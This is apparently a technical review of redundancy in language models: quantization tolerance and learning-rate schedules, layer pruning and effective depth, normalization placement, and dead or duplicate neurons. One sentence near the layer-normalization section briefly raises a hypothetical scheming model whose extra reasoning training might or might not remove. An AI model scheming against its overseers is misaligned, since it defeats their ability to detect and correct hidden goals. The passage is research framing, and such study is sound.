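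Reducing numerical precision generally harms small models more than large ones. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether quantized models could still define rare words. In one family, the 350-million-parameter model lost 60.2 percent of this ability at roughly 3 bits per weight, while the 3-billion-parameter model lost only 8.1 percent at roughly 2 bits.

### Why can a model tolerate rounding?

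The approximation behind Optimal Brain Damage applies here too. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, use it to estimate how much the loss rises when rounding changes the weights θ by Δ:

L(θ + Δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ ΔᵀHΔ = ½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where H is the Hessian and κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of Δ. A model tolerates rounding if its weights move only a short distance or if the loss is fairly flat in the direction they move. The approximation works only for small changes and can fail badly at 2 or 3 bits.

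Neither condition requires any component to be idle. Of the two-neuron networks in the first section, one tolerated rounding although it needed both neurons, and another had an idle neuron but did not tolerate rounding.

A model with 4-bit weights also runs the same heads and neurons on every token as the 16-bit original. The discarded bits may be relevant to how much knowledge each parameter stores, but discarding them doesn't free a head or a neuron for other work.

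Some of the tolerance may also come from other components compensating for the damage. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) rounded the weights of a few retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, to 4 bits. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network offset part of the damage to the output. In both model families tested, a larger share of the damage reached the output in the larger models. This is consistent with the finding that large models generally tolerate rounding better, because the experiment targeted particular heads and measured the share of their damage that remained.

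### Does more training data make models more fragile?

If a model has more precision than it needs, longer training might gradually put that precision to use. Two studies from November 2024 seemed to show this happening. Kumar and colleagues trained models with 30 to 220 million parameters on 1.5 to 26 billion tokens, rounded the finished weights and measured how much the loss rose. They fitted the formula

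δ = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c).

Here δ is the increase in loss from rounding, D the number of training tokens, N the number of parameters and P the number of bits per weight after rounding. C, a, b and c are positive constants fitted to the results, with a ≈ 0.51, b ≈ 0.34 and c ≈ 0.59. Rounding therefore increases loss more in models trained on more data and less in larger models, and each bit removed multiplies the increase by about 5.4.

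Extra training data can eventually make the rounded model worse, because each addition lowers the loss before rounding by less while the damage from rounding keeps growing. Kumar and colleagues saw this in their smallest model at low precision. Their formula predicts that at 8 bits it would happen only with an unrealistically large amount of data.

Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, studied Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded checkpoints of six models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, to 2, 3 and 4 bits. Their formula is

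δ = k · D^β / (N^α · P^γ),

with D, N and P as before and k ≈ 0.017, β ≈ 0.53, α ≈ 0.23 and γ ≈ 5.5. The γ here is a power applied to the number of bits and is unrelated to the γ in the formula for effective parameters.

The two formulas agree closely on how damage grows with training data. Chen and colleagues found much slower growth when the network could adapt to rounding during training.

| Study | When the rounding happens | What is rounded | Exponent on training tokens | Damage after ten times as many tokens |
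|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | After training | Weights | 0.51 | × 3.2 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | After training | Weights | 0.53 | × 3.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | During training | Weights | 0.16 | × 1.4 |
| Chen and colleagues | During training | Weights and activations | 0.07 | × 1.2 |

Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated well beyond their data, which stopped at 206 billion training tokens. They predicted that 4-bit rounding would raise the loss by 0.2 nats in a model with seven billion parameters trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens. That rise cuts the probability that the model gives to the correct next token by roughly a fifth. By their estimate, a model with 405 billion parameters would need nearly 50 trillion training tokens before rounding raised its loss as much.

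Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training compresses more information into the weights, so the same disturbance destroys more of it. Ouyang and colleagues point out that weights change a lot early in training, when a rounding error is small by comparison, but change little near the end. A problem with this second explanation is that the size of the changes also depends on the learning rate, which developers normally reduce during training.

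### The case for learning-rate decay

This setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. Many developers lower it gradually along a cosine curve, so a checkpoint that has seen more data has usually also trained at a lower rate. Others hold the rate constant for most of the run and then reduce it quickly in a final "cooldown". With this second schedule, researchers can separate the effect of the data from that of the rate.

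Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* that the 2024 studies mostly measured the effect of the learning rate. They rounded the weights of hundreds of checkpoints from six open model families and recorded the percentage increase in loss. One of the models, the three-billion-parameter SmolLM3, was trained at a constant learning rate for about ten trillion tokens. The error from rounding its weights to 4 bits rose early on, stayed roughly flat for trillions of tokens, and rose sharply only when the learning rate began to fall. Under the 2024 formulas, the error would have more than tripled with every tenfold increase in data.

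OLMo 2 follows a similar pattern. Its developers trained models with 1, 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on four to six trillion tokens while the learning rate fell along a cosine curve, then reduced the rate steeply over a short final phase. The error from 3-bit rounding grew slowly during the first phase and sharply during the second. This evidence is weaker than SmolLM3's because the final phase also switched to higher-quality data.

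The developers made each of the three larger OLMo 2 models by averaging the weights of several versions whose final phase of training used different data. Rounding degraded each averaged model less than it degraded any of the versions that went into it, even though averaging doesn't undo any training.

The controlled experiments avoid the problem of changing data. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model on one dataset at a constant learning rate. They branched off cooldowns after 12, 28, 46, 64 and 82 billion tokens, and the main run finished at 100 billion. The final models had similar 4-bit errors, even though some had seen about eight times as much data as others. The team also repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' work. With a cosine schedule, the error again grew with the amount of data. With a constant rate and a cooldown, it stopped growing in the 160-million-parameter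 model and grew more slowly in a 70-million-parameter model.

They also found that rounding degraded models less when they were trained with a higher peak learning rate, even when their loss before rounding was similar. Rounding moved the weights of these models further (a larger ‖Δ‖² in the approximation above), but the loss around them was flatter (a smaller κ), which more than compensated. The average curvature of the loss, measured by the trace of the Hessian, likewise stayed stable while the learning rate was constant and rose abruptly during the cooldown.

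*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) also supports the link between a falling learning rate and fragility. They studied why models that train longer sometimes forget more when developers later fine-tune them on a new task, and concluded that lowering the rate leaves a model in a region where the loss curves more sharply.

The learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the increase in error. Error rose slightly during the constant-rate phase of the 160-million-parameter run, and it still grew with the amount of data in the 70-million-parameter model. Kumar and colleagues checked a second schedule, but the rate fell in that one too, so the check can't show whether the falling rate is responsible. Chen and colleagues found that an eightfold change in the peak rate barely affected the error in quantization-aware training. But their networks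 had adapted to rounding, so this is weak evidence about models rounded only after training.

### Does longer training use up the surplus?

If the 2024 formulas describe a direct effect of data, then training gradually uses up a model's spare precision. Ouyang and colleagues take this view, and propose using the damage from rounding to judge how thoroughly a model has been trained. By this measure, a model that loses almost nothing at low precision would still have room to learn.

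Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues' results show that this gauge is unreliable. The same model would look undertrained just before its cooldown and much more fully trained just after it, despite having seen only a little more data. After the early rise, SmolLM3 lost hardly any of its tolerance over ten trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, so the amount of training alone is a poor guide to how much precision a model can still lose.

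It's still possible that a network starts to use its spare precision during the cooldown. At a high learning rate, each step may disturb the weights too much for their finest digits to carry information, and smaller steps would let those digits settle. The loss does fall during the cooldown, as this account predicts. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues tested keeping the rate constant and averaging recent checkpoints instead. At full precision, averaging improved the model less than a cooldown did, but after 3-bit rounding the averaged model beat all the cooled-down ones. Some of the improvement from a cooldown may therefore depend on fine precision, but a model can improve without becoming so sensitive to rounding.

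Watts and colleagues provide more direct evidence that training on more data need not make a model more fragile. Under the usual training method, their models also became more sensitive to later fine-tuning as the number of training tokens grew. They then tried sharpness-aware minimization, which searches for weights where the loss stays low after a small disturbance. They applied it for 50 billion tokens to an OLMo 2 model already trained on four trillion. Rounding to 4 bits then did 40 percent less damage than it did after ordinary training for the same number of tokens.

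Most of the growth in the 2024 studies therefore seems to come from how training ended. Data seems to have a smaller effect, which may matter most in small models. Even if data had a large effect, it would affect only the precision of the weights. A model could lose all its tolerance for rounding and still be full of duplicates, like the redundant network in the first section.

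## Can whole layers be removed from a language model?

Unlike rounding a layer's weights, deleting the layer removes its computation, so it tests more directly whether a network does unnecessary work.

### Why a transformer can run with a layer missing

Write xₗ for the residual stream at one token position when it enters layer l. The layer computes an update fₗ from the stream and adds it:

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + fₗ(xₗ).

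After L layers, the stream is the original token vector plus all the updates:

x_L = x₀ + f₀(x₀) + f₁(x₁) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

Deleting a layer removes one term from this sum and may change every later term, because each layer computes its update from a stream that earlier layers have changed. If we delete layer l, the next layer receives xₗ instead of xₗ₊₁. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* that losing one term would hardly matter if the terms were numerous and independent. Because the terms depend on each other, the damage should be small only if the deleted layer barely changed the stream. Deleting an early layer disturbs more of the network, so they predicted that deep layers would be easier to remove.

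Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, proposed a simple measure of how much a layer changes the stream, called block influence:

BIₗ = 1 − average of (xₗ · xₗ₊₁) / (‖xₗ‖ ‖xₗ₊₁‖).

A layer's block influence is one minus the cosine similarity of its input and output, averaged over the tokens of some sample text. The similarity is 1 if the input and output point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. *FoldGPT* (2024) found a similarity above 0.9 for most intermediate layers, so their block influence is below 0.1.

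A layer with a low score can still be important. Suppose the stream holds two numbers, and a layer changes it from (10, 0) to (10, 2). The layer's block influence is 0.02, but if a later neuron uses only the second number, deleting the layer cuts that neuron's input from 2 to 0. A layer that doubles the stream from (10, 0) to (20, 0) also scores low, with a block influence of zero.

### The early results

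Gromov and colleagues used angular distance, a measure similar to block influence, to find the consecutive layers whose input and output were most alike. They deleted all of these layers and repaired the model with a small amount of retraining, which they call healing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, Llama-2 models kept most of their accuracy until 45 to 55 percent of their layers were gone, when accuracy dropped abruptly to the level of guessing. The drop came at about 35 percent for Mistral-7B, 25 percent for Phi-2 and 20 percent for the Qwen models.

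Men and colleagues deleted the layers with the lowest block influence, without retraining. Removing 10 of Llama-2-13B's 40 layers lowered its MMLU score only from 55.0 to 52.2.

Results in both papers also suggest that MMLU understated the damage from removing layers. When Men and colleagues cut about 27 percent of Llama-2-7B, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which tests summaries of news articles, fell from 19.4 to 0.67. The 13-billion-parameter model's XSum score fell much less, from 23.5 to 17.6. Gromov and colleagues found that pruning any number of layers harmed performance on the GSM8K word problems. They suggested that training may not make good use of the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers may store most of the knowledge needed for question-answering tests.

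### What did the multiple-choice tests miss?

In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed 25 percent of the layers from several models, then fine-tuned each pruned model on answers written by the original. Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90 percent of its original score on classification tests, where it only had to rank a few given answers. It kept 63.4 percent on tasks where it had to write the answer, such as maths and code. Part of the gap is probably because a model can guess correctly when the possible answers are given.

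To make recovery easier, they then fine-tuned all the remaining weights of the pruned models on GSM8K's training problems. Llama's score rose from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, compared with 79.3 percent before pruning. Qwen2.5-7B reached 65.2 percent, compared with 89.4 before pruning, and Mistral-7B reached only 11.3 percent, compared with 46.1.

Long answers give a damaged model more chances to go wrong, but Shrestha and colleagues showed that removing a layer can also take away some of a model's ability to do arithmetic. They deleted one layer at a time and asked questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Removing certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply reduced its accuracy on 200 such problems. Removing one particular layer from Qwen caused a similar loss in code, where the model often failed to close its parentheses.

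Whether more training could repair this damage is still unclear. When Zhao and colleagues pruned Llama3-8B gradually, its GSM8K score fell little, although that model started from a lower score and lost neurons as well as layers. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth, however, is a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. Even after Shrestha and colleagues fine-tuned it further, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the score of its baseline. They treat this result as only suggestive because the two procedures differ in many ways, and they don't claim that recovery is impossible.

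Removing layers also reduces how much a model's accuracy improves when it writes out more reasoning before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) allowed Qwen3-8B between 512 and 8,192 tokens of reasoning on hard maths and science questions. Once they had removed two or three layers, allowing more tokens barely helped. With one layer removed, the model still mostly benefited from longer reasoning, although in another of their tests, its accuracy on AIME24, a set of maths competition problems, collapsed after a single removal. The smaller s1.1-7B lost much of the benefit after losing just one layer.

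Fine-tuning on 10,000 worked examples improved the more heavily pruned models, but they fell further behind the original as the token limit rose. The pruned models often repeated the same doubt or deduction, much like the models in Nguyen and colleagues' work on deleting individual weights. Sampling up to 32 attempts at each problem did not close the gap either. Removing two layers can therefore barely change a model's score on an exam with short answers but severely impair its long reasoning.

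### What do the later layers do?

Csordás, Manning and Potts tried to measure directly how much layers depend on one another. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025), they ran a prompt through Llama 3.1 70B and recorded each layer's update. They then reran the prompt with one layer skipped and measured how much the updates from later layers changed relative to their original size. Most of these measurements used ten GSM8K problems.

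Skipping a layer in the first half of the network substantially changed the updates made by later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed those updates much less, although it changed the model's prediction for the current token about as much. Skipping second-half layers only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the very top.

The later layers are therefore active and help predict the next token, but they rarely produce intermediate results that other layers use. To see what they do instead, Csordás and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream at an intermediate layer directly into next-token scores. From around the middle of the network, the leading candidates increasingly matched those in the final prediction. The second half seems mainly to adjust the probabilities of candidates that the first half already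 found.

If models used their depth flexibly, harder problems should involve later layers. To answer a question about the birthplace of a novel's author, for example, a model has to identify the author before it can retrieve the birthplace, so the second step should happen in a later layer than the first. Csordás and colleagues calculated an average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens, for questions with different numbers of steps and for maths problems of different difficulty. The average did not increase with the number of steps or with difficulty. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small increase.

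They also trained linear maps to predict the internal vectors of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. This suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more layers, but a good linear match can't prove that two layers do the same thing.

Transformers can, however, learn to use more of their layers. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on maths problems, and these models used more layers for later steps of a calculation. Fine-tuning a pretrained Llama model on maths mostly failed to produce this pattern. How these models use depth therefore depends at least partly on what they are trained on, and may be hard to change afterwards.

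### How much of the depth is effective?

Effective depth is the number of layers that later layers or the output depend on. By that definition, the layers in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B count. In practice, researchers use a narrower measure, the point where a network stops building up intermediate results and starts refining its prediction.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, located this point in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They used three measures:

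- the layer at which updates stop cancelling parts of the residual stream and begin to reinforce it;
- the layer at which the logit lens prediction has moved at least halfway towards the final one, measured by KL divergence (the difference between two probability distributions);
- the layer at which the logit lens's top five tokens first overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3.

The table gives their results on GSM8K as a share of each model's total depth.

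| Model | Layers | Updates begin to reinforce | KL divergence halves | Top five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 28 | 43% | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 65% | 85% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 73% | 91% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-32B trained on long reasoning | 64 | 67% | 88% | 92% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that effective depth stays a roughly constant share of total depth as models grow. They found that effective depth was no greater in models trained to write long chains of reasoning, and no greater on competition maths than on easier tasks. These results agree with the causal experiments on difficulty and suggest that reasoning models improve by computing over more tokens instead of computing more deeply on each one.

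Hu and colleagues' numbers are much less informative about how many layers a model wastes. Depending on the measure, 27 percent or 6 percent of Qwen2.5-32B's layers are ineffective. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on GSM8K, the three measures give effective depths of 7, 61 and 86 percent. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are simple and somewhat unstable.

### Which layers are redundant?

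Gromov and colleagues found that deeper layers were generally the most similar to their neighbours, except for the last layer. *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (Moumen, Sun and Woodland, 2026) supports this finding in systems that feed encoded speech into a pretrained language model. The same deep layers looked redundant whether the input was speech or text. After repair training, Llama-3.1-8B could lose 43.8 percent of its layers before its word error rate rose by more than a quarter. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that attention heads that attend mostly to the first token, and can be removed with little loss, are concentrated in deeper layers.

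Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, reached the opposite conclusion by removing single layers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B and measuring the perplexity. Removing the first layer destroyed the models, but after the first few layers, removing deeper layers did more damage. By this test, the shallower layers are more redundant.

The choice of test probably explains much of this disagreement. Chen and Wei measured perplexity without healing, whereas Gromov and colleagues based their main claim on exam accuracy after healing. If later layers mainly refine probabilities, removing them should raise perplexity but often leave the best answer ranked first. Men and colleagues similarly found that deleting layers in order, starting with the deepest, worked well for MMLU but relatively poorly for perplexity.

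Deleting a whole layer can hide which part of it matters. When Men and colleagues deleted the last layer of Llama-2-7B, its perplexity rose from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only that layer's attention raised it from 7.60 to 7.65, so almost all the damage came from losing the MLP.

Layers can also become more similar yet harder to remove. When Moumen and colleagues fine-tuned the language model inside a Qwen2.5-7B speech system, the layers they had marked for pruning became more similar, with the average angular distance falling from 0.35 to 0.32. But the share of layers they could remove fell from 28.6 to 17.9 percent. They suspect that fine-tuning created dependencies between layers that angular distance does not capture.

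Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared block influence with two tests based on the model's output. The interchange test swaps the positions of two layers, and the replacement test copies one layer's weights over another's. In both tests, a small change in the predicted probabilities marks the pair as similar. Garcia used each method to choose three layers to delete, then measured the rise in perplexity on a short sample of Wikipedia text without retraining. The table also lists the deleted layers, numbered from zero.

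| Method | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange | +10% (15, 17, 20) | +40% (24, 25, 26) |
| Replacement | +48% (28, 31, 32) | +39% (9, 10, 11) |
| Block influence | +20% (7, 11, 17) | +490% (2, 3, 5) |
| Random choice | +17% (10, 20, 25) | +40% (14, 19, 22) |

On Llama, the two swap tests selected completely different layers and did equally well, but a random choice did no worse. When five layers were removed, both swap tests did better than the random choice, with a rise of about 85 percent compared with 142 percent. Block influence did far worse, at 765 percent, because it selected early layers that the rest of the network depended on. But it did better than both swap tests when Garcia removed five layers from the smaller Pythia-1.4B, with a rise of 187 percent, compared with 378 for interchange and more than 2,300 for replacement.

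A swap test can also miss the damage that deletion would cause. In the redundant network from the first section, swapping the two identical neurons or copying one over the other would change nothing, but removing one would halve the output. Similarly, layers that contribute independently may work in either order and still both be necessary. Whether a layer counts as redundant therefore depends on the test, as it did for single neurons.

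### Does layer normalization waste depth?

One proposed cause of underused layers is the position of layer normalization, an operation that rescales a vector to a standard size. Most modern language models normalize the input to each attention or MLP block but leave the residual stream itself alone. This arrangement is called Pre-LN. The original transformer used Post-LN, which normalizes the stream after every update. If F is the attention or MLP computation and l now counts these blocks separately, the two rules are

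Pre-LN: xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + F(LN(xₗ))

Post-LN: xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + F(xₗ)).

Under Pre-LN, the stream grows as updates accumulate, so later updates of the same size change its direction less. Suppose every update has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream so far. After l updates, the stream has length √l, and the next update has a block influence of 1 − √(l/(l + 1)). This falls from 0.11 after 4 updates to 0.008 after 64. Training could compensate by giving later layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that weight decay discourages this.

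Post-LN prevents the growth but makes deep networks hard to train. By Chen and Wei's estimate, the gradient that passes back along the residual path shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each block. It halves every two blocks, so the early layers of a deep network receive almost no training signal. Their alternative, called Keel, uses

xₗ₊₁ = LN(L · xₗ + F(LN(xₗ))),

where L is the total number of blocks. The gradient now shrinks by a factor of only L/√(L² + 1) per block, and the product over all L blocks approaches 1 as the network gets deeper.

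Chen and Wei trained Pre-LN and Keel models with three billion parameters and 512 blocks on the same 250 billion tokens. At the same peak learning rate, Keel averaged 55.5 on 14 benchmarks and Pre-LN averaged 52.3. Keel also did better at two lower learning rates, by 1.0 and 3.3 points. In a separate comparison of depths, Keel scored 1.7 points higher with 64 blocks, 1.2 with 128, 3.8 with 512 and 3.0 with 1,024. Removing a shallow layer hurt Keel more than Pre-LN, which suggests that Keel made more use of its shallow layers.

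This is good evidence that the standard design performs worse than it could, but weaker evidence that the growing stream is the cause. Keel also changes the strength of the residual path and adds a second normalization, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of where the normalization happens. Multiplying the stream by L makes each update very small relative to the stream, at least early in training, so larger relative updates can't easily explain the gains. Better gradients seem a more likely explanation. Chen and Wei work at ByteDance and trained most of these models on private data, so independent replication would be valuable. They also expect smaller gains in networks that are wide relative to their depth.

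If the result holds, gradient descent routinely leaves a serious inefficiency in place, since a different design performs better with the same data and about the same number of parameters. Gradient descent can't fix this inefficiency because it only adjusts the weights, and the fix requires moving a normalization step. The finding is therefore little evidence about inefficiencies that training could remove by changing weights, such as the extra reasoning of a scheming model.

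The underused later layers in ordinary models are a closer comparison, because their function is learned. They still lower the training loss by refining the next-token probabilities, so the gradient tends to preserve what they do. They are inefficient because they might have learned to carry out further steps of reasoning instead. Gradient descent may never train them to do this if several layers would have to change together before the loss improved. The small maths models did learn to use more depth, which suggests that this obstacle can be overcome when deeper computation lowers the loss enough on the training data.

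## Why do some neurons never fire or duplicate others?

The later layers of a language model process every token, even if they could make better use of their position. Their MLPs can contain neurons that stay at zero on all the text researchers have tried, and neurons that compute the same thing as a neighbour.

### How a ReLU neuron dies

*Maxwell's Demon at Work* (2024) calls a neuron inactive if it outputs zero on the entire training set, and dead if it becomes inactive during training and stays that way. One training step can kill a neuron. For example, a neuron with output a · max(0, wx + b) might be trained on inputs of 1 and 2, with targets of 0.5 and 1. It starts with w = 1, b = 0 and a = 1, so its outputs are twice the targets. If the loss is half the squared error, averaged over the two examples, the gradients are 1.25 for w, 0.75 for b and 1.25 for a. The table shows the result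 of one step at two learning rates.

| | w | b | a | wx + b at x = 1 | wx + b at x = 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.31 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 0.875 | −0.075 | 0.875 | 0.8 | 1.675 | 0.06 |
| Learning rate 1 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.25 | −1 | −1.25 | 0.31 |

Both steps go in the right direction, but the larger one overshoots. The sums are now negative for both inputs, and the ReLU is flat below zero, so all three weights have zero gradient. The neuron is stuck at its original loss, although w = 0.5, b = 0 and a = 1 would fit perfectly.

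*Deep Learning Activation Functions* (2024) accordingly reports that high learning rates and large negative biases make the problem worse. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) adds adaptive optimizers, which set a separate step size for each weight and sometimes make large jumps. Momentum, which keeps weights moving in the direction of recent steps, may also contribute. *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU* (2020) found that shrinking the range of the targets killed more neurons only when training used momentum. A plausible reason is that momentum keeps pushing a neuron further into the flat region after its gradient has vanished.

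Weight decay that shrinks w and b by the same factor can't revive a dead neuron by itself, because wx + b moves toward zero but stays negative. In the first layer, decay can revive a neuron only if it leaves the bias unchanged and the bias is positive. *Activation Functions in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) argues that ReLU neurons often go silent for a while but rarely stay silent throughout training, whereas *Synaptic Stripping* describes networks where they die early and never recover. Both can be true, since a neuron above the first layer can recover if the layers below it are still changing.

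### How many neurons in a language model are dead?

The best-known count comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied OPT, a family of open ReLU models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The researchers ran more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, code, legal text and other material through the models and recorded which neurons ever fired. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 percent of neurons never fired. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models generally had more of them.

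Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers mostly detect simple patterns, such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so a large model can dedicate individual neurons to some of them. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that each fired for just a few tokens, usually variants of one word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. These detectors weren't copies of one another. Each layer mostly covered tokens that the layers below had missed, so together the layers covered over 10,000 tokens, though none covered more than about 1,500.

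Some neurons respond to a single word, so others may respond to something so rare that it never appeared in the sample, as Voita and colleagues acknowledge. A pattern that occurs on average once in 20 million tokens has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a sample of that size. In a training run of 100 billion tokens, it would occur about 5,000 times, and the neuron would receive a gradient each time. Some "dead" neurons may therefore be useful in training even though they never fired on the sample. Voita and colleagues also found neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, regardless of its content, and these would have been counted as dead in a sample of only later positions.

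A neuron's silence on a narrower set of inputs is even weaker evidence that it never fires. In *Sharing Matters*, Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024) gave the model BLOOMZ-7B factual questions in ten languages and measured its neurons' activations at the last token of each question. They counted a neuron as non-activated on a question if its value was zero or below in all ten translations. Most neurons were non-activated on any given question, but fewer than 10 percent of these were non-activated on every question in the test.

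### Do newer models have dead neurons?

OPT's numbers don't carry over to most current models, which have replaced ReLU with a gated design. *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among its users. Each neuron in this design has two sets of incoming weights, u and g, and its activation is

s = (x · u) × SiLU(x · g), with SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)).

The second factor is the gate's activation function, SiLU, which is exactly zero only at z = 0. At z = −10 its value is about −0.0005 and its slope is about −0.0004, so a gated neuron can output almost nothing while its weights still receive a tiny gradient. Any count of dead neurons in such a model therefore depends on the threshold below which the researcher treats an activation as zero.

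If we put a ReLU back in the gate, neurons can die again. When x · g is negative on every input, the gate and its slope are both zero, so u, g and the neuron's outgoing weights stop receiving gradients. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters in both forms. They also tried an L1 penalty, which adds a small constant times the average absolute activation to the loss. The table shows how many of the 5,632 neurons per layer were nonzero on an average token, and the average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests.

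| Model | Non-zero neurons per layer | Language-model loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU gate | 5,632 | 2.240 | 47.1% |
| ReLU gate | 911 | 2.255 | 46.4% |
| ReLU gate, L1 penalty | 29 | 2.297 | 46.2% |
| ReLU gate, L1 penalty, dead neurons revived | 29 | 2.298 | 46.6% |

With the penalty, more than 30 percent of neurons were dead on average across the layers. Most of them died within about the first billion of 30 billion training tokens. Cetin and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it did not fire during a training step of about a million tokens. This is a much smaller sample than Voita and colleagues used, so the figure probably includes more neurons that fire rarely. Cetin and colleagues describe the penalty's effect on performance as negligible. Accuracy hardly changed, but loss rose from 2.255 to 2.297, which increases perplexity by about 4 percent. The accuracy tests may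 be too coarse to detect this difference.

The penalty makes some neurons stop firing because it pulls every active neuron's activation towards zero. A neuron keeps firing only if its contribution lowers the language-model loss by enough to offset the penalty on its activity. Once it is silent on every input, neither the loss nor the penalty acts on it. The penalty can therefore remove active computation that helps little, but the unused weights remain in the network.

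To test whether the dead neurons were a missed opportunity, Cetin and colleagues moved the gate weights of every dead neuron a tenth of the way towards fresh random values after each training step. This almost eliminated dead neurons. Accuracy rose by 0.4 points and the loss did not improve, so having the extra neurons available helped very little. But the penalty still limited each layer to an average of about 29 active neurons per token, so the experiment doesn't show how much the revived neurons would have helped without that limit.

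### When silent neurons are a problem

Dead neurons can do more harm when the task keeps changing. In reinforcement learning, for example, the training targets shift as the system improves. In 2023, Sokar and colleagues reported that networks trained this way to play Atari games accumulated "dormant" neurons. They called a neuron dormant if its average absolute activation, divided by the average for its layer, fell below a small threshold, so a dormant neuron can still fire weakly.

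In game-playing agents, the number of dormant neurons grew during training, and most of them stayed dormant. An image classifier did not show this growth when trained on fixed labels, but did when the experimenters kept reshuffling the labels. Giving the dormant neurons new incoming weights and setting their outgoing weights to zero improved the agents. A neuron that went silent because it was useless for early targets is unavailable for later ones, so how much an idle neuron limits the network depends on whether the network still has something new to learn.

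### Groups of neurons that can go without any loss

A neuron that fires may also be unnecessary. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2024) catalogues the surplus neurons a network can contain while still computing its function exactly. Each neuron contributes a · f(wx + b), where f is its nonlinear function.

| Surplus | Condition | What it adds to the output | How to remove it |
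|---|---|---|---|
| Zero group | Same w and b, outgoing weights sum to 0 | Nothing | Delete the whole group |
| Duplicate group | Same w and b, outgoing weights sum to a | a · f(wx + b) | Keep one neuron and give it the outgoing weight a |
| Constant neuron | w = 0 | a · f(b) on every input | Add a · f(b) to the next layer's bias and delete the neuron |

The merge of two duplicates is ordinary algebra. With b = 0,

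a₁f(wx) + a₂f(wx) = (a₁ + a₂)f(wx).

Two neurons with outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.9 are thus equivalent to one with 1.2.

Neurons that are not copies can also be merged if the network only sees a limited set of inputs. If x always lies between 0 and 2, max(0, x + 5) and max(0, x + 7) never reach their flat part, so their sum equals 2 · max(0, x + 6). A ReLU neuron that is always on adds no nonlinearity, so it can be as unnecessary as one that is always off, though its output changes with the input and ablating it would have an effect.

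Whether two duplicates stay duplicates depends on their outgoing weights. Write δ for the rate at which the loss on an example changes with the network's output. While both neurons have the same incoming weight w, the gradients are

∂L/∂aᵢ = average of δ · f(wx)

∂L/∂wᵢ = aᵢ × average of δ · f′(wx) · x.

If two neurons have the same incoming weight w, their outgoing weights, a₁ and a₂, receive the same gradient. The gradients of their incoming weights are a₁ and a₂ times the same average over the training examples, which is a simple case of a theorem in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*. If a₁ = a₂, the neurons get identical updates and remain copies. If instead a₁ = 0.3, a₂ = 0.9, w = 1 and the average is 1, a step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes the incoming weights to 0.97 and 0.91, so the neurons are no longer copies. Neurons with different outgoing weights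 remain copies only if the average is zero, as it is when the network fits every example perfectly.

This holds for plain gradient descent. Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. This largely cancels the factors 0.3 and 0.9, so uneven copies whose outgoing weights have the same sign should separate much more slowly.

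### Why would training produce duplicates at all?

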